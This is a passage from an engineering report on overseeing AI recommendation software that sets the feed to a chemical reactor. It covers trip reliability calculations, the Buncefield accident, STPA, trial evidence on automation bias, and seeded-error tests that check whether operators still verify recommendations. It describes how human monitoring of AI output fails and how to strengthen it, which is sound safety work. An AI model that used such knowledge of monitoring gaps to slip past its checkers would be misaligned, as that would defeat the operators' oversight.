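A new software version affects the frequency of the initiating event instead. If the new version makes one dangerous recommendation a year, the plant has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first year. The plant would need about three years without a dangerous recommendation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than one a year. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the version. The plant can learn more by running the new version on last year's recorded data and counting how many of its recommendations exceed the written limit.

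Growth in volume is the easiest change to overlook, because nobody has to change a setting. The fuel-storage guidance warns that the number of tank fillings can grow for commercial reasons without anyone realising that the barrier analysis depended on that number.

### When the trip has to act more than once a year

If the company extends the software to make 200 recommendations a shift with the same error rate, ten recommendations a year will be dangerous. An operator who can spare three hours a shift has time to check only 36 of the 200. Even if the operator catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones among those 36, the overall miss probability is about 0.87, and the trip has to act almost nine times a year.

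At that rate, the trip's PFD of 0.01 no longer describes how often it will fail. IEC 61511 uses a PFD only for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, which it calls low demand mode. The reason lies in how engineers calculate the figure. Chambers gives the simplified formula:

average PFD = dangerous failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A trip can break without anyone noticing until the next test. If it breaks at a random moment, it stays broken for half the test interval on average. If the plant tests the trip once a year, a PFD of 0.01 therefore means 0.02 dangerous failures a year, or one every 50 years.

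The trip breaks only 0.02 times a year, and its first failure to act reveals the fault, so staff can repair it. With ten demands a year, multiplying by the PFD would predict 0.1 failures to act a year, which is too high because it counts demands that would arrive after the repair. The frequency of dangerous failures, which the standard gives per hour, therefore replaces the PFD. For this trip, it is 0.02 ÷ 8,760, or about 2.3 failures per million hours.

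In practice, the trip's breakdown becomes the initiating event. Demands now come about every five weeks, so soon after the trip breaks, the reactor will overheat with only the relief system left:

runaways per year = dangerous failures of the trip per year × PFD of relief system

This gives 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002 a year, which is 20 times the tolerable frequency. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because a test will occasionally find the fault before the next demand. Allowing for that reduces it to about 18 times the tolerable frequency.

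The formula no longer includes the operator. With ten dangerous recommendations a year, reducing the miss probability from 0.87 to 0.3 would cut the demands on the trip from nearly nine a year to three, but if the trip broke, a demand would still usually occur before its next test. Better checking starts to make a clear difference only when it brings the demands below about two a year. To meet the target through the trip alone, the plant would need a trip that failed dangerously no more than once in 1,000 years, which is 20 times as reliable as the present one.

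This method covers only breakdowns. A working trip can still fail if it cannot handle a particular kind of demand, such as a reaction that heats up faster than the valve can close, and these failures increase with the number of demands. Frequent use may also wear out the valve.

Human errors also increase with the number of demands. The fuel-storage guidance expresses human error as a probability per task and equipment failure as a rate over time. Ten times as many dangerous recommendations therefore lead to ten times as many misses, even if the operator checks each one as carefully as before, while the equipment fails no more often.

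Markussen and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem. As automation grows, control functions that nobody classified as safety-critical may have to work continuously to keep the process safe. Aircraft and car manufacturers deal with this by developing the control function to a very high standard, which requires specialist knowledge and a lot of money. Few buyers of recommendation software for a chemical plant will have planned for that.

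### Limits, trips and slower changes

A fixed limit stops the software from setting a dangerous feed rate. The device that enforces this limit should sit between the software and the valve and have its own temperature probe. Neither the software nor its supplier should be able to change the device's settings. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI in general, in which a conventional system with predictable rules, called a "Guardian Angel", runs alongside the AI and takes over when the risk rises.

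The protection the device provides depends on whether it limits the recommendation or the feed itself. A device that only blocks excessive recommendations would not help if the recommended cut were too small, no recommendation appeared or the operator refused an urgent cut. A device that holds the actual feed at or below the limit would reduce the feed in all three cases as the reactor warmed. Assuming a PFD of 0.1 for either device and no credit for the operator, the five events listed earlier would place 0.48 demands a year on the trip with the first device and 0.21 with the second.

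About half of that 0.21 comes from concentrated feed, which the limit does not account for. Valiaveedu lists failure to set an adequate limit as a separate fault, along with failure to track changes in the system and failure to hold the process within the limit. At the reactor, a new feed supplier could cause a failure to track changes without anyone touching the device.

A second trip could measure pressure instead of temperature and close a different valve. If it also has a PFD of 0.01 and fails independently of the first, it would reduce runaways a hundredfold. But two trips at one plant may share a power supply or a maintenance crew. If one in 20 failures of the first trip also disables the second, the second has about a 0.06 chance of failing when the first has failed, and it reduces runaways only about seventeenfold.

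Limiting how fast the software can raise the feed gives people more time to respond. If the limit is 2 per cent an hour in total, a dangerous increase takes longer to overheat the reactor, and a high-temperature alarm can sound well before the trip has to act. The operator who approved the increase gets no credit for answering that alarm, so somebody else would have to respond.

A plant could return the software to an advisory role, in which it suggests a feed rate and the operator enters it by hand. This would help a plant with a veto window, because changes would no longer take effect when the operator does nothing. At a reactor that already requires approval, it may achieve very little, even though it seems the most cautious option, because an operator who would have approved 450 litres an hour could just as easily type it in.

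The table compares the frequency of runaways under each remedy, as a multiple of the tolerable frequency, without crediting the operator who approves the recommendations. The limit and the second person who answers the alarm each have a PFD of 0.1. The plant tests its devices once a year and repairs any fault that a demand reveals.

| Remedy | One dangerous recommendation a year | Ten a year |
|---|---|---|
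| None | 10 | 20 |
| Advice only, if operators copy the advice | 10 | 20 |
| Slower changes and a second person | 1 | 10 |
| Limit on the feed that ignores concentration | 1.9 | 12 |
| Limit on the feed that allows for concentration | 1 | 2 |
| Second trip | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second trip and limit that allows for concentration | 0.06 | 0.1 |

For the present reactor, the second trip is the best single choice because it responds to overheating whatever the cause. If the company expects the volume to grow tenfold, no single remedy in the table is enough. Adding a second person looks as good as the better limit at the present volume but is much less effective at the higher one, because the number of human misses rises with the number of demands.

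The plant should not count the limit and the operator's check as two independent barriers if both use the same table, because an error in the table would defeat both.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot with petrol. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the regulators who investigated, the level gauge stuck at 03:05 while the tank continued to fill. Three alarms took their signal from that gauge, so none sounded. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

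The supervisors had about two and a half hours to notice that the level had stopped rising, but they usually relied on the alarms. They had one screen for several tanks, and Tank 912's display was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

Tank 912 also had an independent high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves automatically. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. On paper, the tank had an automatic barrier behind its operators, but without the padlock that barrier could not work.

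Many other depots had no automatic barrier. Industry standards recognised the benefit of an independent high-level alarm but did not generally require anything to stop the flow automatically. According to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), two layers that both depend on operators can fail together, because an abnormal event that distracts operators from the gauge might also keep them from answering the final alarm. The board recommended a system, physically and electrically separate from the gauge, that would stop the filling automatically. The fuel-storage guidance made such a system the benchmark in 2009.

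Chambers's comparison of depots before and after the accident shows that operators still control the filling, check levels and respond to alarms, but now have an electromechanical layer behind them. The reactor could follow the same pattern. But the missing padlock shows that a plant also has to test the automatic layer and understand how it works, or it will have stopped relying on the operator only to rely on a device that doesn't work.

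The demands on that layer had also grown. Throughput at the site had risen fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because the site took over a neighbouring terminal's business in 2002. Tank 912's gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the accident, a rate of about 50 a year. Even if the supervisors had dealt with 24 of every 25 such faults in time, the switch would have had to act about twice a year.

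### The systems-theory objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and argues that barrier calculations miss an important class of accident. Components can each work as their designers specified and still cause an accident by interacting in a way that nobody foresaw. Multiplying failure probabilities cannot reveal such an accident, because no component has to fail.

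Buncefield supports much of her case, although equipment did fail there. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the site through one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The Competent Authority also found that the site relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was inoperable. An analyst who assigned each a separate PFD would have missed this interaction.

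Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The next step is to draw who or what controls the process, which commands they give and what information they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally looks for reasons why somebody might give it. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the operator's command "approve", they are:

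| How the command can be unsafe | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the process needs it | The operator does not approve an urgent cut in feed |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The operator approves too large an increase |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves an increase that the software calculated 40 minutes ago, when the reactor was cooler |
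| It ends too soon or continues too long | A standing permission for small increases remains in force after the feed changes |

The third row is new. In the earlier analysis, a recommendation was either sound or dangerous, but a sound one can become dangerous while it waits on the screen. This is easy to fix by making recommendations expire after a few minutes.

The reason for an unsafe approval may lie in the information the operator has. Suppose two reactors share a cooling-water supply, and each has its own operator and its own copy of the software. Both copies recommend more feed at the same time. Each operator checks carefully and approves the increase because it is within the written limit for that reactor. Together, the reactors need more cooling than the supply can provide, and both overheat, even though the software, the limits and the operators all worked as the plant intended.

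The temperature trips can still act if the interaction leaves them intact, because a trip responds to heat whatever the cause. This is why Markussen and colleagues insist on independent detection. The same reasoning does not cover barriers that the interaction impairs. If both trips failed to act and the reactors vented into a relief line that engineers had sized for one reactor, the relief system's PFD of 0.01 would no longer apply.

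STPA's own weakness is that it does not estimate how often a problem will occur. It can show that an operator might approve an outdated recommendation, but not whether this would happen once a year or once a century. It also tends to produce long lists of possible problems, and a plant with a limited budget has to decide which to fix first.

| Problem at the reactor | Barrier calculation | STPA |
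|---|---|---|
| Operator misses 30 per cent of dangerous recommendations, not 10 | Shows that runaways triple | Helps to explain the misses |
| Trip has to act nine times a year | Shows that the PFD no longer applies | Does not measure it |
| Recommendation is out of date | Includes it only if an analyst lists it | Finds it through the timing question |
| Two reactors share cooling water | Includes it only if an analyst lists it | Can find it in the control diagram |
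| Company has to choose between a limit and a second trip | Compares their effects | Does not rank them |

An engineer can therefore use STPA for the first step of the procedure and the barrier calculation for the rest. The outdated recommendation and the shared cooling water become two more initiating events, each with its own rough frequency. The shared cooling water event also needs a separate PFD for the relief system, because the usual value of 0.01 is based on only one reactor venting.

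## Strengthening the operator's check

A plant can often improve the operator's check sooner and at lower cost than it can add a second trip or a feed limit, but a better check cannot replace either one. Safety engineers generally prefer changing the equipment over measures that need people to behave differently. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, apply this preference, known as the hierarchy of controls, to automated systems. Removing the hazard comes first, then substitution, then engineering controls such as alarms and displays. Procedures and training come fourth, ahead only of personal protective equipment.

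### Evidence from a source the software does not use

An operator cannot catch an error that does not show in the only available reading. A separate instrument addresses this problem, and DNV (2024) lists independent detection of an unsafe condition among the barriers for AI in the petroleum industry.

The reactor operator already has a separate temperature reading but cannot see the feed concentration. Each year, 0.1 recommendations are within the written limit but dangerous because of the concentration. Suppose the plant installs a concentration meter that the software does not use, and rewrites the limit to allow for concentration. If operators then miss 30 per cent of these cases instead of all of them, demands on the trip fall from 0.64 to 0.57 a year. The plant pays for the meter and its calibration, and each check takes a little longer.

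The instrument helps only if people look at it. About a third of the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator were not seen to check a second instrument when the first one failed.

A second figure on the operator's screen does not independently confirm a recommendation if the same software produced both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not make it more likely to be correct. Participants who saw agreement still followed the advice more often, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

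Agreement between two separate temperature probes is some evidence that the reading is right. But if a supplier adds a message that "all models agree", operators may check less without any better reason to trust the recommendation. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling the user what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

### A refusal that always leads to a safe state

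Refusing a recommendation doesn't make the reactor safe if the feed needed to be cut. The plant can solve this by making the "refuse" button reduce the feed to a low preset rate, through a valve and controller that the software does not use. The operator still has to press the button, but staff can test everything that happens afterwards the same way they test the trip.

Cutting the feed after every refusal would reduce production. Operators refuse about 292 sound recommendations a year, and if each refusal led to half an hour at the low rate, the plant would run at that rate for 146 hours a year. Operators who know that refusing lowers production may also become reluctant to refuse. The controller could limit both effects by cutting the feed only when its own probe shows the temperature rising.

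### Three drilling scenarios

Engineers have proposed a similar arrangement for oil and gas wells. In 2026, Havtil described work by Rodica Mihai and colleagues at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, on how people can monitor and control drilling systems that make their own decisions. The researchers use three hypothetical scenarios:

- An autonomous system makes drilling decisions from uncertain data. The driller cannot see enough of what it is doing to intervene in time.
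- An AI system manages the pressure in the well while an operator supervises. The operator loses track of the situation because the display does not show what the decisions are based on.
- A planning tool built on a language model produces a drilling plan that contains errors. People who do not understand the model's limits use the plan incorrectly.

For the first two, Mihai's main proposal is Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves the operation into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the operator at once. The operator then has time to understand the situation before taking manual control. According to Johnsen and Park, people need up to about 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, so a low feed rate should keep the reactor safe for considerably longer than that.

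The researchers also want displays to suit the user. A driller needs to see how uncertain the data is and what the system is doing, while someone in a more supervisory role needs to know the system's limitations. Both need limited information, because too much would make the situation harder to follow. Mihai also asks how to detect automatically when systems from different suppliers assess the same situation differently.

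The third scenario needs a different remedy because there is no running process to put into a safe state. Someone has to check the plan before work starts, and they need information about where the model is unreliable.

These scenarios illustrate how incidents could develop, but they do not measure how often drillers would miss a problem or how many more problems they would catch with a better display.

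### Fewer approvals, kept for high-consequence actions

Too many requests leave people too little time for each check and encourage them to approve by habit, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing the software to make users stop and think at strategic points. They also recommend rotating the people who oversee the software and training them to recognise their own fatigue.

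The benefit would be largest if the company extended the software to 200 recommendations a shift, of which the operator has time to check 36. If the operator checks an arbitrary 36, the miss probability is about 0.87. If the plant instead sends the operator the 36 with the most serious possible consequences, and these include nine-tenths of the dangerous ones, the miss probability falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37.

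If the software uses its own confidence to choose which recommendations need approval, its high-confidence mistakes will go through without the operator's approval. The plant should set the rule instead, based on the size and direction of the change. It should also add up successive small increases, so that a large total increase is reviewed even when each step is too small to need approval.

*Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (ESC Congress, 2026), a presentation of a randomised crossover trial, reports that clinicians could leave half of a language model's outputs unreviewed without losing diagnostic accuracy. This supports selective review in general, but overall accuracy can stay the same while a rare and dangerous error gets through. A plant would therefore still need to know which errors were in the unreviewed half.

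### A judgement recorded before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making them answer before they see it. The best-known early test appears in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In this online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

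Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows the results when the suggestion was wrong.

| Condition | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

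By the formula used for the medical trials, wrong suggestions completely misled 84 per cent of people who saw them immediately (1 − 8 ÷ 49) and 45 per cent of those in the forcing conditions (1 − 27 ÷ 49). Forcing therefore removed nearly half the effect, and its three versions did not differ significantly. However, it did not improve overall performance, so it probably reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. Participants also gave the most protective designs the lowest ratings.

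Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, Schlicker and colleagues expected answering first to help, but in the final block the physicians who did so got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for the others. Each group had only 24 physicians and scores varied widely, so the margin of error on that gap is about 14 percentage points either way. Answering first may not have done harm, but the trial produced no evidence that it helped. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent.

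In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American clinicians did better when they saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the result does not show which order is better for catching them.

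In their trial, however, the clinicians who answered first entered their answers into the AI system, and its supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. At the reactor, the software should therefore finish its recommendation before it receives anything the operator has entered.

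The results may conflict because a heart murmur is ambiguous, while the carbohydrate content of a meal is a matter of fact, but nobody has tested this explanation. A reactor operator could also record facts, by entering the separate temperature reading and the highest permitted feed rate before the screen shows the recommendation.

Answering first would add a modest amount of time at the present volume. When Everett and colleagues excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case. Over 20 checks, that would add about half an hour to each shift.

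### Warnings that a recommendation may be wrong

A general statement that software can make mistakes doesn't help an operator decide which recommendation to examine. Buçinca and colleagues tested a more specific message, which showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this message did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only an explanation.

A warning from other systems has had better results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy after their earlier experiment with flawed medical advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

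The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two nudges, which are prompts that influence a decision without restricting it. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial under the same title, set out the planned colours:

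- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100 per cent.
- Green meant that all three models were 100 per cent confident.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points. If it did similar harm here, the nudges undid about half of it, but the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly all, given the width of the interval.

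The score covers all six cases and several parts of the physicians' reasoning, so it cannot be converted into a miss probability. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1, the model that gave the advice, and the other two may miss some of the same errors. The planted errors were probably easier for the rating models to detect than errors a model makes by itself.

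A warning light would be less useful at the reactor than in the trial, because dangerous recommendations are rarer there. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was often justified. Suppose a light at the reactor came on for 90 per cent of dangerous recommendations and only 2 per cent of sound ones. It would still give about 292 false warnings a year and at most one true one, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

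Operators can also fail to act on a sign that something is wrong. In the heart-sound trial, many physicians failed to act on the mismatched pictures. A display should therefore state the problem and what the operator should do, for example "feed concentration outside the tested range: use the manual limit".

### Explanations

Suppliers often provide explanations so that users can spot faulty reasoning. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) likewise reports that clinicians often fail to identify flawed models even with tools meant to expose the flaws.

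In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions misled them whether they appeared as a label alone, with written reasoning or as highlighted text. A wrong recommendation can come with a well-written explanation, and readers may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Some explanations do help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. The form of the explanation also matters. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists improved most when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice.

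For the reactor, a useful explanation would list the inputs behind the recommendation, such as "temperature 82°C, feed concentration 30 per cent". An operator can check these against the separate gauge and the delivery note in a few seconds. A paragraph about why more feed would improve production gives the operator nothing to check.

### A second reviewer

Two people who each miss 30 per cent of dangerous recommendations would together miss 9 per cent if their failures were independent. That would bring the reactor operators' miss probability just below 0.1. But both people see the same recommendation and the same gauge, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Under THERP's formula for low dependence, the second person misses 33.5 per cent of the dangerous recommendations that the first missed, and the pair misses 10 per cent overall. Under high dependence, the pair misses almost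 20 per cent.

People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this with 36 people, some of whom shared the job of checking an automated process in a simulated chemical-plant control room. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) reviews experiments with simulated chemical plants in which people made fewer checks when they had a partner. In one experiment, two people together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person working alone.

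Checking one after the other seems to work better. In Cymek's own two experiments, people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Neither member made less effort when the second could not see what the first had marked, but the second spent significantly less time searching when the marks were visible. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so a second inspection was worthwhile even when the second inspector relied on the first. Pairs whose second member could not see the marks also raised more false alarms than individuals.

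Cymek also describes a study of document checking in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. The reactor operators are in the same position as the checkers who missed more errors, because both operators would be checking the recommendations of software that is nearly always right.

A second reviewer at the reactor should therefore compare the recommendation with the limit before learning what the first reviewer decided. Checking all 14,600 recommendations twice would take another 1,200 hours a year, so the plant would probably reserve the second review for large increases.

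### Training that includes real automation failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In the trial of flawed advice described earlier, physicians still showed this bias after taking an AI course.

Operators who have experienced an automation failure make fewer errors than those who have only been told about the risk, but only errors of some kinds. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group experienced the system failing to report some faults, while the other was only told that failures might occur. The group that had experienced the failures later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors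 of omission, but was just as likely as the other group to follow a wrong diagnosis.

At the reactor, this kind of training might help operators notice that the reactor is warming while the software recommends nothing, but it would not necessarily help them refuse a dangerous increase. To practise refusing, they would need to receive wrong recommendations during training, and Bahner and colleagues did not test whether this works. The plant also has to pay for simulator sessions on top of the regular practice that maintains manual skills.

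### Ranking the measures by evidence

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they would stop additional dangerous recommendations. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal that leads to a safe state | No trials with operators, but staff can test the equipment directly | Lost production after needless refusals |
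| 2 | Evidence from a separate source | Reveals faults in the software's inputs, if operators look at it | Another instrument to maintain |
| 3 | Second reviewer who works blind | Pairs found more than individuals in several experiments | Staff time and more false alarms |
| 4 | Warning about a particular recommendation | One randomised trial with planted errors | Too many false warnings when errors are rare |
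| 5 | Fewer approvals | Mostly indirect | Errors in the unreviewed recommendations |
| 6 | Judgement recorded first | Trials conflict | Time, and users dislike it |
| 7 | Training with real failures | One small experiment, with no effect on following wrong advice | Simulator time |
| 8 | Explanations | Many studies, most of which found little or no protection | May make wrong advice more convincing |

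The first two rank highest because part of their effect comes from equipment and does not depend on the operator becoming more sceptical. Explanations have been studied many times, but they rank last because most of those studies are evidence against them.

### Two measures applied to the reactor

Suppose the plant adopts the safe refusal and also makes operators record the separate temperature and the limit before they see each recommendation. We can optimistically assume that this recording step works as well as the forcing tested by Buçinca and colleagues, which nearly halved the share of people misled. At the reactor, it would reduce that share from 0.28 to 0.15 and the miss probability from 0.3 to about 0.17.

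The table shows the demands on the trip per year, on the assumption that operators recognise too small a cut as often as too large an increase. It does not include rare failures of the valve that carries out the refusal.

| Initiating event | Now | Judgement first | Safe refusal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rate is above the limit | 0.24 | 0.136 | 0.24 | 0.136 |
| Feed is too concentrated | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
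| Recommended cut is too small | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| Software recommends nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operator refuses an urgent cut | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.536 | 0.47 | 0.353 |
| Runaways compared with the tolerable frequency | 6.4 times | 5.4 times | 4.7 times | 3.5 times |

The safe refusal has a larger and more certain benefit than recording a judgement first. If recording a judgement first works no better than it did in the heart-sound trial, the second column of figures will match the first. Even at 0.17, the operator's miss probability would be too high for the operator's check to receive any credit in a formal study.

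Neither measure changes how often the software makes a dangerous recommendation, or the 0.01 failure probabilities of the trip and the relief system. They also don't reduce the 0.2 demands a year that concentrated feed and missing recommendations together place on the trip. Even if the operators caught every other error, runaways would still be twice as frequent as the company tolerates.

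## Testing the human check in service and showing that it works

A seized safety valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it, so engineers close such valves at fixed intervals, which they call proof testing. An operator who has stopped comparing recommendations with the gauge also looks like one who still does, because both approve nearly everything and the reactor runs normally.

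### Why a person needs a proof test

The formula for a trip's average PFD, failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2, gives a rough idea of how often to test a person. Suppose each reactor operator starts approving without looking about once every two years, and only a test reveals it. With yearly tests, the operator is not checking for 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2, or 25 per cent, of the time, and monthly tests reduce that to about 2 per cent. The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that failing a test restores the habit of checking. Even so, a yearly test, roughly what Bridges and colleagues expect for each operator and response, could be far too infrequent for a plant that can tolerate a miss probability of only 0.1.

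Bridges and colleagues rank the evidence for a PFD from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic data, predicted values and data from the site itself. A SPAR-H estimate is a predicted value, and error rates taken from medical trials are at best generic data. Only tests at the reactor can provide site data, the strongest evidence.

Testing a person is harder than testing a valve in one respect, because an operator who knows that a test is coming will check more carefully.

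### Threat images in airport baggage screening

Airport security screeners have the same problem as the reactor operator, because they look at thousands of harmless bags and hardly ever see a bomb. For more than twenty years, airports have dealt with this through threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately reveals whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat. A message also appears when the screener misses a projection (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

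An early evaluation by Maguire and Dunn for the US Federal Aviation Administration concerned screeners who also had to check a machine's output. When an automated explosives detector raised an alarm, they had to decide whether the bag was harmless or a real threat.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The machines were set to project a threat into 2.9 per cent of bags. To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners found real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the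 images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item.

But the images were easier to find than the real items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, while their average score on the images was higher, and was at least 90 per cent after the first two and a half years. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90 per cent on images would find 90 per cent of real threats. Some of the images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise others, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

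Easy tests also fail to separate good screeners from poor ones. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's scores on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33 after seven months for 333 cabin-bag screeners, who found nearly all the images. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

The share of threats found can also mislead because a screener can increase it by raising the alarm more often. In the cabin-baggage group, individual screeners raised an alarm on anywhere from 0 to 19 per cent of ordinary bags. A test programme at the reactor should therefore also record how often each operator refuses sound recommendations.

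### Seeded errors at the reactor

The equivalent for a recommendation system is a seeded error. This is a deliberately wrong recommendation, made harmless, that tests whether the operator catches it. For example, the screen might show a recommended feed rate above the written limit.

Making a seeded error harmless takes some engineering. Suppose the plant seeds 60 errors a year and operators approve 30 per cent of them. If the device that blocks these approvals fails once in 100 times, the tests cause 0.18 dangerous feed changes a year. Real dangerous recommendations cause 0.3 a year, so testing would raise the demand on the trip by more than half. The plant should instead lock the feed valve at its present setting before the seeded error appears, confirm the lock with a separate controller, and cancel the test if the confirmation does not arrive.

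Other precautions follow from how the reactor works:

- The test changes only the software's screen. The separate gauge, the alarms and the trip always show or use true values.
- The test ends at once if the temperature starts to move or a real alarm sounds.
- The operator learns the result immediately after deciding, before a refusal can reduce the feed.
- The screen then shows the current recommendation, and the operator checks it from the beginning.

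If the plant ends tests during disturbances, it will not test operators when they are busy, which is when they are most likely to skip a check. The plant can test those conditions on a simulator, but operators there will know that something is likely to go wrong.

The reactor operators can know that the plant runs unannounced tests, while a random schedule decides the shift and the time. The screeners at the European airport likewise knew that projected images measured their performance, but not which bag would contain one. The shift supervisor, who might drop a hint, should not know the schedule either. Seeded errors must also look like the software's own. If they always arrive on the hour or take a second longer to load, operators will learn to recognise tests by those signs instead of noticing the dangerous recommendation. The plant can reduce this risk by basing seeded errors on mistakes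 the software has made.

Seeding also changes the miss probability it is used to measure. People find rare targets less often than common ones, and airports insert threat images partly to counter this. With 60 seeded errors a year, about one recommendation in 240 would be dangerous or appear so, instead of one in 14,600. Operators would probably check more carefully as a result, which is good for safety, but the measured miss probability would then apply only while the seeding continued. If a plant stopped seeding after a three-month campaign, a good result would not be evidence of how well operators checked afterwards.

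Gan and Gan point out that tests of detection can also reveal automation bias. The plant could give operators the same faulty feed rates on a simulator with and without the software's recommendation. If they catch 95 per cent without it and 70 per cent with it, they miss about 26 per cent of the faulty rates they would otherwise have caught (1 − 70 ÷ 95). The plant could use that figure instead of the one borrowed from doctors.

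### How many tests are enough

An operator who passes five tests out of five has not shown a miss probability of zero. Someone with a miss probability of p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only one time in 20:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Tests with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss probability | Chance that an operator who misses 30% passes them all |
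|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 12 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 28 | 10.1% | less than 0.01% |
| 29 | 9.8% | less than 0.01% |

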